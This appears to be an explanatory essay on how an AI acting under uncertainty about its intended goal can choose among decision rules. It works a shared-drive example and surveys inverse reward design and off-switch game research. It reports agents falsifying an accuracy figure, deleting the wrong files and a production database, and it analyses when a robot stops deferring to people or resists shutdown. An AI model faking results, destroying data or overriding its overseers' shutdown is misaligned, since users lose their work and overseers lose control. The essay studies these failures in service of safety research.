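# Robust satisficing, minimax regret and expected value when an AI cannot tell which goal was intended

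## Why several goals can fit the same instructions

People tell an AI system what they want by writing an instruction in plain language, writing a reward function (a formula that gives each outcome a score), or showing it examples of good behaviour. Each method leaves some situations uncovered. An instruction to tidy a folder doesn't cover what to do with the only copy of a contract, and a driver who demonstrates a route on dry roads doesn't show how to drive it on ice. The system then has to act on evidence that fits more than one goal.

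Decision theory offers several rules for acting when a system cannot tell which goal was intended. A system using expected value averages over the possible goals. One using minimax regret limits how far its choice can fall short of the best one available. One using robust satisficing looks for a result that is good enough across as many possibilities as it can. The rules can lead to different actions on the same evidence, and some of those actions do far more damage than others when the system has the goal wrong.

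The *intended reward* is the reward function that scores outcomes the way the designers want. The system does not observe it. Instead, it has a *proxy reward*, either written by its designers or learned, which may differ from the intended reward. A *reward hypothesis* is a candidate for the intended reward that fits the evidence so far. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and its *return* is the total reward it is expected to collect under a given reward function. The same policy can therefore have a different return under each hypothesis.

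*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) gives three reasons why proxies go wrong: people find it very hard to turn preferences into exact numbers, they would have to do so for every state and action, and they tend to confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good it is as a step towards something else.

### What an instruction leaves out

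Of these channels, plain language probably leaves the most goals open. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, describes an agent running on GPT-5 that was told to ensure a proposal's acceptance. The agent deleted the section on the proposal's weaknesses and changed an accuracy figure from 37% to 95%, although polishing the grammar would also have fitted the instruction.

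In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, plus six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or absent. They ran five language models in four harnesses (the software that carries out a model's tool calls), for 20,160 runs in all. With the full text, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and respected the constraints in 98.7%. When the text omitted the constraints, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but respected the constraints in only 4.7%, and no run did both. Part of this drop comes from the design, because the evaluators held agents to restrictions that the request no longer stated, in environments with tools whose use violated them, and an agent could hardly have guessed them all. But users also forget to mention restrictions, and they cannot tell from the finished task that the agent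 broke one.

The wording can also leave open which object the user means. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine software operations such as deleting stale branches and rolling back releases. They kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied only the instruction, across 2,208 prompts. Among runs in which the agent acted, it did the right thing and touched nothing else 67.9% of the time when the prompt named its target exactly. At the vaguest level, where a phrase like "the old one" matched several objects, it did so 8.6% of the time and acted on the wrong object 75.1% of the time. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible target from the surroundings and went ahead.

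### Goals that more of the same data cannot separate

Enough evidence can sometimes settle which goal the designers meant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied how an observer can infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone who pursues it, and they distinguished a superficial ambiguity from a serious one. The superficial ambiguity is mostly a matter of units, since multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives. The serious ambiguity arises when two goals both make the observed behaviour optimal but would require different behaviour in another environment. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose the environments freely can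 remove the serious ambiguity entirely with a small (logarithmic) number of experiments.

Designers rarely have that freedom, and inside one environment some ambiguity survives any amount of data. Part of it is harmless. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ is the discount on future reward. The added terms cancel along any path except for one that depends on the starting state, so no policy gains on another. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a classic result for one standard model of expert choice is that behaviour in a fixed environment leaves only a shift of this sort open.

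*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether it matters that the data leave the reward ambiguous. Write f(R) for the data that a reward R would generate and g(R) for what the system needs to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. This condition often holds in the training environment but can fail badly when the system uses the learned reward in a new one.

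Suppose that in training an action leads to state A or state B with equal odds. One reward function gives 1 for reaching either state, and another gives −9 for A and 11 for B. Both average 1, so they favour the same behaviour in training. If the system moves to a place where the action leads to A nine times in ten, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −7. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the odds change, for any value one picks, some reward function fits the training behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, so it does not cover simpler rewards.

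Simpler rewards have a version of this problem too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a teacher who gives unlimited, error-free feedback in one environment. If a second environment offers trade-offs between features that the first never did, then some wrong set of weights fits all the feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second. Using varied environments helped, as Amin and Singh's result would suggest. In a small grid world, a learner taught in well-chosen layouts behaved optimally in layouts it had never seen, while a learner given the same amount of feedback, spread at random, did not.

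All of this assumes that the demonstrator is reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward R plus a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). With a suitable planner, any reward fits any behaviour. A person who eats well may want to be healthy and choose sensibly, or may want to be ill and get every choice backwards. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second explanation, because flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity. Watching the person in more environments need not help either. The simplicity argument depends on what counts as a "reasonable" programming language, which the paper defines only semi-formally. Still,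 it seems hard to avoid the conclusion that someone has to supply assumptions about human reasoning that observation cannot provide.

### Belief about the goal, and the rule for acting on it

Bayes' rule makes the consequence for a system's beliefs exact. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities of the reward hypotheses after the system has taken the evidence D into account. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability and gains or loses according to how well it predicts D. If two hypotheses predict D equally well, then

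P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D) = P(H1) / P(H2).

When two goals produce the same training behaviour, more data of the same kind does not change the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio depends only on the prior, which comes from whoever built the system.

Even a perfect posterior over the intended reward does not determine what an AI should do. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) first infer a posterior from the proxy reward, then pass it to a separate, risk-averse planner. Another planner could take more risk with the same posterior.

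The AI may also have no credible posterior over the possible goals. Under *deep uncertainty*, nobody can give probabilities that the parties would trust or agree on. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) report a standard definition with two grades: either one can list the plausible alternatives but not rank them by likelihood, or one knows only that one does not know. They also point out that the engineers and policy analysts who work on deep uncertainty mostly offer ways to frame a decision, and are sometimes reluctant to say how to make it. For goals, the first grade corresponds to what Regan and Boutilier call the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with current knowledge and attaches no probabilities to them.

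### A shared drive with too little space

An agent receives the instruction to free up space on a shared drive. Three reward hypotheses fit:

- H1, free as much space as possible (probability 0.6)
- H2, free space but keep files that people are using (0.3)
- H3, free space but never lose a record that has no other copy (0.1)

The agent can purge everything it has permission to delete, prune old files, move files to an archive, or only report file sizes. The returns below are invented and use the same scale for all three hypotheses. An action's *regret* under a hypothesis is the best return available under that hypothesis minus the action's return.

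| Action | H1 (0.6) | H2 (0.3) | H3 (0.1) | Weighted average | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | 10 | 0 | −20 | 4.0 | −20 | 23 |
| Prune | 8 | 6 | −6 | **6.0** | −6 | 9 |
| Archive | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.7 | 2 | **5** |
| Report | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | **3** | 7 |

Four rules lead to four different actions. Under the *most-likely rule*, the agent purges, because that is the best action under H1, the most probable hypothesis. Under the *expected-value rule*, it prunes, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.0 is the highest average. Under *minimax regret*, it archives, because the best returns under the three hypotheses are 10, 6 and 3, and archiving never falls more than 5 short of them. Under the *worst-case rule*, or maximin, it compares only each action's lowest return, and so it reports file sizes.

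Scoring every goal on a single scale matters because the choice of units can change the decision when the system weighs one goal against another. Multiplying the H3 column by ten doesn't change how H3 ranks the four actions, so for H3 alone this is the harmless change of units that Amin and Singh describe. But the averages become −14.0, 0.6, 6.5 and 5.7, and the expected-value rule now favours archiving.

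The most-likely rule avoids that problem and needs less computation, because the system plans for only one goal. It also matches much of the field's practice. Amin and Singh describe earlier work as a series of methods for selecting one reward from all those that fit. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested behaved similarly, settling on one plausible target and going ahead, but the experiments do not show that the models compute probabilities over goals.

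Acting on the most likely hypothesis ignores nearly everything in the table. The agent purges whether the loss under H3 is 20 or 20,000. The rule gives no guidance when two hypotheses tie, which can happen when both fit the same training behaviour. The agent's choice also depends on how finely someone divides the hypotheses. If H1 is split into three variants with probability 0.2 each (free as much as possible today, this week, this month) and every return stays the same, H2 becomes the most likely hypothesis at 0.3, and the agent prunes instead. It does so even though its beliefs about the consequences of its actions haven't changed, and the other three rules would still give the same answers as before.

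### What "safer" means

Comparing the rules requires defining "safer", and one number is not enough to capture it. Four measures cover most of what people worry about.

The **worst loss under the intended goal** is how badly an action can turn out on the reward the designers had in mind. If that is H3, purging scores −20 and pruning −6, while archiving still scores 2. The agent cannot compute this figure for its actual situation because it does not know the intended goal, but experimenters can because they set the goal.

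**Irreversible harm.** Two actions can have the same loss even though only one leaves room for repair. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including cases in which an agent deleted files after being asked to archive them. Of the harmful cases with known recoverability, 40% could not be fully recovered from. People tend to report disasters, so the collection is weak evidence of how often agents cause them, but it suggests that the H3 column is realistic. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 case at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups.

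An agent that only ever reports file sizes destroys nothing, but it is of little use because the drive stays full. Huang and colleagues score completing the task and respecting its constraints separately, so a good score on one can't hide a poor score on the other.

Asking the user a question can supply evidence that training lacked. Suppose the agent could learn for certain whether H3 is the intended goal. With probability 0.9 it is not, and the agent prunes; otherwise it reports. The average return rises from 6.0 to 6.9, so under the expected-value rule the question is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 0.9 on the same scale. The hard part is choosing the right question. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations with how much it would vary if the person cared about it. It then names the features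 it is unsure about and requests more demonstrations.

Current agents differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question on 52% of underspecified office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23% and Gemini 3 Flash on none. All three models have since been superseded. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents asked on 1.7% to 44.5% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. They asked more often when the target was less clear, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage. Agents seldom ask when a constraint is left unstated. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions, success on the tasks with missing constraints would have risen from zero to 3.2%.

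## Theory: averaging over the possible goals

An agent that follows the expected-value rule behaves as if it had a single goal. Take a fixed policy and write d(s, a) for how often, on average, it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Its return under a reward function R is the sum of d(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. If hypothesis i has probability pᵢ and reward Rᵢ, the average return is

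Σᵢ pᵢ Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) = Σ d(s, a) [Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)].

The bracket on the right is an ordinary reward function, the probability-weighted mean of the hypotheses. The agent can compute this mean once, discard the separate hypotheses and plan with the mean alone.

The choice therefore doesn't depend on how much the hypotheses disagree. On the shared drive, pruning returns 8, 6 or −6 depending on the hypothesis, for an expected value of 6.0. An action that returned exactly 6 under all three would score no better, even though it carries no risk. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues paired inverse reward design with a risk-averse planner. Planning for the average would have discarded the uncertainty that inverse reward design had estimated.

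*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proves that the same algebra applies to language models for a population of users who each have their own reward function. Only the mean reward for each response affects the average, so a response that half the users love and half find harmful can score the same as one that everybody finds mediocre.

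*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the best policy for the mean reward also has the lowest average regret. In the example, the best returns under the three hypotheses are 10, 6 and 3, which average 8.1. Pruning falls short of that by 2.1, the lowest average regret of any action.

### The blend and the likeliest goal

Some methods that infer rewards from demonstrations average the candidate rewards, and others keep only the most probable one, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. These two rules can favor very different actions. If H1 and H2 stay at odds of 2 to 1, and q is the probability of H3, the hypothesis that records without another copy must survive, then pruning averages (22/3)(1 − q) − 6q and archiving averages 5(1 − q) + 2q. Archiving has the higher average when q is above 7/31,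 or about 0.23.

| Probability of H3 | Averaging | Most-likely rule |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.23 | prune | purge |
| 0.23 to 0.40 | archive | purge |
| 0.40 to 0.67 | archive | report |
| above 0.67 | report | report |

The averaging agent never purges, and it becomes more careful well before H3 is the most likely goal. The agent that acts on the most likely goal switches from the most destructive action to the least useful one when H3 becomes more likely than H1.

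Archiving is not the best action under any of the three hypotheses, and some researchers count this kind of result against averaging. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that a mean reward can produce a policy inconsistent with the demonstrations, because the mean includes many rewards that fit the demonstrations badly. That objection seems fair if the aim is to reproduce what the demonstrator did, but it is weaker for the shared drive, where archiving is attractive because it does tolerably well whichever goal the user had in mind.

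### The argument from the axioms

The classic argument for averaging doesn't mention AI. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between gambles with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions on its preferences:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
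- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

An agent that meets all four acts as if it assigned a number (a utility) to each outcome and maximized the average. The averaging comes mainly from independence. Under that axiom, an agent that would rather prune than archive should also prefer "prune on heads, wait on tails" to "archive on heads, wait on tails", since the two plans differ only on heads. Leonard Savage later extended the result to choices where no probabilities are given. An agent that satisfies his axioms acts as if it had probabilities as well as utilities, so deep uncertainty alone does not justify abandoning averaging.

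Completeness is probably the easiest condition to doubt. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that some options are incommensurable: neither is better, yet they are not equally good. If two options were equal, slightly improving one would settle the choice, but in a hard case it doesn't. A single weighted reward rules such cases out. Wang's example is the software that plans a self-driving car's path. Engineers add up safety, comfort and progress using weights tuned on test scenarios, and nobody defends those weights as an ethical judgement. Wang is writing about an agent with several objectives, whereas the agent on the shared drive has one objective and doesn't know which. But a blended reward still needs an exchange rate, here between freed space and lost records.

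The theorems also prove less than people sometimes infer from them. They show that some set of utilities exists, but not that those utilities are the returns in the table.

### What an answer is worth

The mean-reward result depends on the policy visiting the same states whichever hypothesis is true. Asking the user breaks that assumption, because the answer depends on the goal and the agent's next action depends on the answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent can replace its distribution over rewards with the mean only if it cannot learn more about the reward.

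An agent that learned the goal before acting would purge under H1, prune under H2 and report under H3, for an average of 8.1. Without asking, it would prune and average 6.0, so under the expected-value rule it should give up as much as 2.1 to learn the goal. This equals the average regret of pruning, because regret measures how far pruning falls short of the best action under each goal. The most-likely agent treats H1 as certain, so it expects 10 from purging and has no reason to ask.

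I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an averaging agent's expected utility. For each possible answer E, the agent picks the action f that is best given E, and

Σ P(E) max_f 𝔼[f | E] ≥ max_f 𝔼[f].

The inequality holds because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the proof requires that the agent maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and that learning not change its options or utilities. Bayesian updating is computationally hard, so a real system might reasonably doubt that it will update correctly. Neth notes that even a small doubt can make it rational to refuse free information.

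### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model of when a machine lets people stop it. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human who knows what the action is worth either allows it or switches the robot off. Let U be the action's value to the human, with being off worth 0. A human who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0 makes waiting worth the average of max(U, 0). Compared with the better of acting at once and switching itself off, the robot gains

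Δ = min{ 𝔼[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), 𝔼[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the agent on the shared drive proposes to prune, and a refusal leaves the drive unchanged, which has a value of 0. The user agrees under H1 and H2 and refuses under H3. Proposing has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.6, compared with 6.0 for pruning without asking.

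The result holds only if the human's decisions track the value of the action. If the switch trips at random, as from a lightning strike, the robot has no reason to wait. A robot that is certain of U waits only if the human never makes mistakes, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is boundedly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

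In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) solve the game for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Waiting is better than acting when correct refusals prevent more harm than mistaken refusals lose in benefit. If the user of the shared drive answers wrongly with probability ε, proposing to prune is worth 6.6 − 7.2ε. Above an error rate of about 8%, the agent does better by pruning without asking.

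The more confident the agent is, the less human error it takes to make it stop deferring. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40. Asking first and following her answer is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable, but Rob stops deferring to her once they mislead more than about 1.2% of the time. Good's theorem guarantees that Rob is willing to hear what Alice thinks, but not that it will do what she says. If her answers misled 2% of the time, Rob would still listen but would book the hotel whatever she said.

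Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for a machine with a sensible prior to override people who are probably mistaken. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the reward correctly, and a correct prior over rewards is presumably just as hard to specify. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, similarly argues that people want an off switch partly in case the system's code contains errors, and that those errors could be in the part meant to make it defer. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the better target is a system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works.

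A machine that knows something the human doesn't may not always defer, even if the human is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with another agent that deletes files. The user knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether its deletion code is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Compatible code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Legacy code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, while modern code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5. If the agent always asks and the user knows only the version, their best average score is 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, they average 1.75. So an agent that shares the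 user's goal completely will sometimes act without permission. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often.

The robot can have a further incentive to resist shutdown when the game lasts more than one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. If the human tells the robot to switch off after it proposes the bad action, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the good one next. Adding a "wait" button fixes this, because the human can then reject one proposal without shutting the robot down, which makes choosing shutdown a clearer signal. If each question carries a penalty, the robot also stops asking about minor things, which most users would want. A robot that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left,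 and so no reason to defer, which is dangerous if what it learned was wrong. The failures in these variants are fairly mild, though, because the robot typically pauses or falls back on cautious behaviour and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected.

### Where the numbers come from

The quality of an averaging agent's choices depends on its probabilities. On the shared drive, raising H3 from 0.1 to 0.25 makes the agent archive instead of prune. When all three hypotheses fit the training behaviour equally well, the designers' prior alone determines which of those figures the agent uses. A goal the designers left out has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect inverse reward design to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

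The units are just as influential. Each hypothesis enters the average as a probability multiplied by a reward, so multiplying the H3 returns by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying the odds of H3 by ten. That was enough to move the agent from pruning to archiving, and a factor of 2.7 would have done the same. Adding a constant to every H3 return, by contrast, raises all four averages equally and changes nothing. (Regret depends on the units too.)

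The axioms fix each hypothesis's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so they don't determine how one point under H1 compares with one point under H3. Observing behaviour doesn't settle the comparison either, because an optimal demonstrator would act the same if all of H3's utilities were multiplied by ten.

### Putting different goals on one scale

A similar problem arises in moral uncertainty, where someone is unsure which moral theory is true and the theories share no unit of value. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that the right decision rule depends on how much structure the theories have. Some theories only rank options, while others also measure how much better one option is than another, and sometimes those measurements can be compared across theories. Plain averaging requires theories that provide such measurements and can be compared in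 this way.

When the utility functions can't be compared, one remedy is to rescale them. Range normalization, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-min, rescales each function so that its best and worst options are one unit apart. Variance normalization divides each function by its standard deviation across the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for variance normalization on the grounds that it most plausibly gives every theory equal influence. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* also favours it, over a principle of Ted Lockhart's that treats the best options under all theories as equally good and the worst as equally bad.

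Applied to the shared drive, with each hypothesis keeping its probability and all four actions counting equally towards the variance, the methods give these averages:

| Action | Original returns | Normalized by range | Normalized by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Prune | **6.0** | **0.79** | **0.65** |
| Archive | 4.7 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Report | 3.0 | 0.25 | −0.76 |

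Multiplying H3 by ten now makes no difference, as intended. But purging now ranks above archiving, because the returns under H3 originally spanned 23 points and those under H1 only 7, and both methods rescale them to a similar size. Range normalization assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every goal, and variance normalization assumes the same about the typical spread. If one of the goals involves something irreplaceable, normalization removes the information that more is at stake under that goal, which a cautious agent needs.

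The results also depend on which options are available. Suppose the agent could also reformat the drive, with returns of 10, −100 and −20. No sensible rule would choose this, and pruning still ranks first under plain averaging. But the new option widens the range of returns under H2 so much that, after either normalization, there is almost no difference between purging and pruning under H2, and the agent now purges.

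According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalization that respects unanimous preferences has this sensitivity to irrelevant options unless it lets one theory dictate the outcome, and none is immune to manipulation by misreported preferences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which adapted variance normalization to agents that act over many steps, also found a case in which an irrelevant option changes the decision. Normalizing over all possible decisions, instead of only the available options, would make the scale more stable, but someone would have to specify which decisions are possible and how much weight each gets.

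AI designers may be better placed than moral philosophers to make the missing comparison, because their hypotheses concern what particular people want, and those people can sometimes supply it. A user might say, for example, that losing the only copy of a contract is as bad as leaving 200 gigabytes unfreed. This judgement is rough, but it preserves information about how much is at stake, which normalization removes.

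### Writing the caution into the utilities

Defenders of averaging answer the charge that it ignores risk by saying that if losing a record is worse than the table implies, the table should be changed. If pruning's return under H3 is lowered from −6 to below −19, archiving has the higher average. The agent can also average a concave function of the return, so that losses count for more than equal gains. Scoring each return x as −e^(−x/5) puts archiving first, at −0.40 against −0.54 for pruning. The agent still maximizes expected utility, but it no longer acts on one blended reward, and the spread of returns across hypotheses again affects its choice.

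An agent with curved utilities and ordinary averaging keeps Good's guarantee, so it never has reason to refuse free information. This is an advantage over agents that give extra weight to the worst case or work without precise probabilities. Neth notes that those agents sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them.

The difficulty is choosing the curve. With the gentler −e^(−x/10), pruning is narrowly ahead again. Curvature also makes the arbitrary zero point matter, which it did not under plain averaging. With the first curve, adding c to every H3 return multiplies that hypothesis's contribution by e^(−c/5). So the reply is mathematically correct, but choosing a curve again requires designers to put numbers on what people want, which they were already failing to do.

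Some proposals avoid part of this by ranking safety above the task instead of weighing one against the other. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits the utility into five parts, with deference to humans at the top and a bounded task reward at the bottom, and separates them by large gaps in weight. Finite gaps still permit trades when the risk is small. If deference is worth a thousand times the largest possible task reward, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it lowers expected utility by a thousandth of that reward, and an averaging agent will take the risk for any larger gain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the task. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.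 Such utilities violate the continuity axiom. They also have the drawback that any reduction in the chance of a safety violation, however tiny, outranks everything the task could achieve.

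## Theory: guarding against the worst case and the largest regret

An agent that averages over reward hypotheses needs a probability for each one. The worst-case rule and minimax regret need only a list of hypotheses, which makes them attractive when the prior is little more than a designer's guess. But the designer must still choose how to scale each hypothesis and which hypotheses to list, and these choices determine much of what the probabilities would have determined.

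### The worst case needs a baseline

Write Vᵢ(π) for the return of policy π under hypothesis i. An agent that follows the worst-case rule solves

max_π min_i Vᵢ(π),

as if an adversary would look at its policy and then pick the least favourable goal. On the shared drive such an agent only reports file sizes. Compared with archiving, it gives up 2 points under H1 and 2 under H2 to gain a single point under H3.

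Even that pick depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding 10 to every H3 return changes no preference under H3, but it raises archiving's lowest return from 2 to 5 while reporting's stays at 3, so the agent archives. Adding 12 instead makes the agent prune.

The same thing can happen in ordinary planning. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of electricity generation in Britain. In some futures, homes switch to hydrogen heating, and the total cost includes a hydrogen network. A planner who minimizes the highest total cost lets the network's cost affect the choice of power stations, although that cost is the same whichever stations the planner builds.

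Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the problem when they gave inverse reward design a worst-case planner. Their appendix compares three baselines:

- **The starting state.** Every hypothesis gives the starting state a value of zero. An agent with very uncertain rewards then tends to stay where it is.
- **Training behaviour.** Zero is what the agent would have earned, on average, by pursuing its proxy reward in training. An unsure agent falls back on what it did there.
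- **Other courses of action.** For hypothesis i, the planner subtracts log Σ exp(Vᵢ), summed over everything the agent could do. This number grows with the amount of reward on offer.

The shared-drive table already uses a baseline of the first kind, because leaving the drive alone is worth 0 under all three hypotheses. For the second kind, suppose the agent learned its job by pruning. Relative to that baseline, pruning scores 0 under every hypothesis and every other action scores below 0 under at least one, so a worst-case agent prunes. It would likewise choose any of the four actions, even purging, if that action were the baseline. A worst-case agent abandons the baseline only for an action that beats it under every hypothesis, and no action on the drive does that to another.

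So a worst-case agent is about as safe as its baseline. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for an agent that manages files but a terrible one for a car on a motorway. The agent's behaviour in training did best in a small comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It is a better baseline for the car, but it preserves whatever the training got wrong.

The third baseline depends less on any single action. For the drive, its values are 10.1, 6.4 and 3.3 under the three hypotheses, each slightly above the best return under that hypothesis. With this baseline, the agent archives. Using the best return itself as the baseline gives minimax regret.

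A worst-case planner must also settle whether the adversary may switch goals partway through a task. Suppose the agent empties two folders. Under one hypothesis, losing the first folder carries a penalty of 5, and under another, losing the second does. Emptying both carries a total penalty of 5 under either hypothesis. But a planner that takes the worst case separately at each step counts a penalty of 10, which neither hypothesis implies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version more reliable. Their planner works from a limited sample of hypotheses, and they suspect that such a sample seldom contains one that is right about every danger.

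### An agent that must not lose ground

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor used the do-nothing baseline to design a low-impact agent. The agent has a set V of utility functions, each shifted so that its expected value is 0 if the agent shuts down immediately. It picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across V is highest. Because shutting down always scores 0, the agent never picks a policy with negative expected utility under any function in V. On the shared drive, this rules out purging and pruning, which both score below 0 under H3.

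The guarantee holds in expectation, given what the agent knows. If the user knows that a folder holds original contracts and the agent doesn't, deleting the folder may look harmless to the agent. The agent also has to predict what would happen after it shut down, including things that are hard to foresee, such as whether people would build another AI.

If V contains both a function v and its negative −v, whatever raises one lowers the other. The agent may then be unable to do anything except shut down.

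Worst-case reasoning doesn't have to stop the agent from learning. Taylor's example has two goals and three outcomes:

| Goal | Outcome x1 | Outcome x2 | Outcome x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| v2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Without evidence, the agent picks the compromise, x3, which is worth 3 under either goal. Suppose that before acting it sees a signal that points to the right goal 75% of the time. Following the signal is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under each goal, which beats 3. The agent has to know how reliable the signal is under each goal, but it needs no prior over the goals. In this example, following any signal that is right more than 60% of the time beats the compromise.

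This protects less than "worst case" suggests, because the agent takes the minimum over the possible goals but still averages over bad luck with the evidence. A quarter of the time, the signal misleads the agent and the outcome is worth 0. The guarantee also works best if the agent starts out with everything people know, but the more it knows at the start, the less it can learn about the goal from later observations.

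Taylor also considered adding an ordinary objective with a small weight, so that the agent would do something useful without lowering any function in V by much. Such an agent might not stop promptly when people press the off switch, because it could learn that the objective was wrong and first try to raise whichever functions it had lowered.

Critics of the design raised two other problems. First, if one function in V is a mistake, and the agent expects people to notice and build a successor without it, the agent seems to have a reason to stop them. But the baseline already includes whatever people would build after a shutdown, so the agent won't do worse on the successor's goal than a shutdown would, as long as that goal is in V. Second, the agent could spend all its effort on one badly scaled function. Setting every function to 0 at shutdown mostly prevents this, but the agent can still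 spend far too much of its effort on a goal that is hard to raise above 0. One suggested remedy is a softer minimum that starts out close to an average and approaches the worst case as the agent gains resources.

### Which goals go on the list

A set of candidate rewards can easily become too large. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, so a designer who keeps every reward that behaviour cannot rule out will keep both v and −v. Smaller sets cause milder forms of the same problem. The cautious robot described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids unfamiliar ground in case it is lava, and they point out that it would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason.

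In the shared-drive example, adding one hypothesis is enough to make a worst-case agent do nothing, if it has that option. Suppose the owner may be about to hand the drive to auditors and want nobody to touch or even scan it, so that all four actions are worth −1 under this hypothesis. A minimax-regret agent is harder to paralyse in this way. It would still archive, because doing nothing falls 10 short of the best action under H1.

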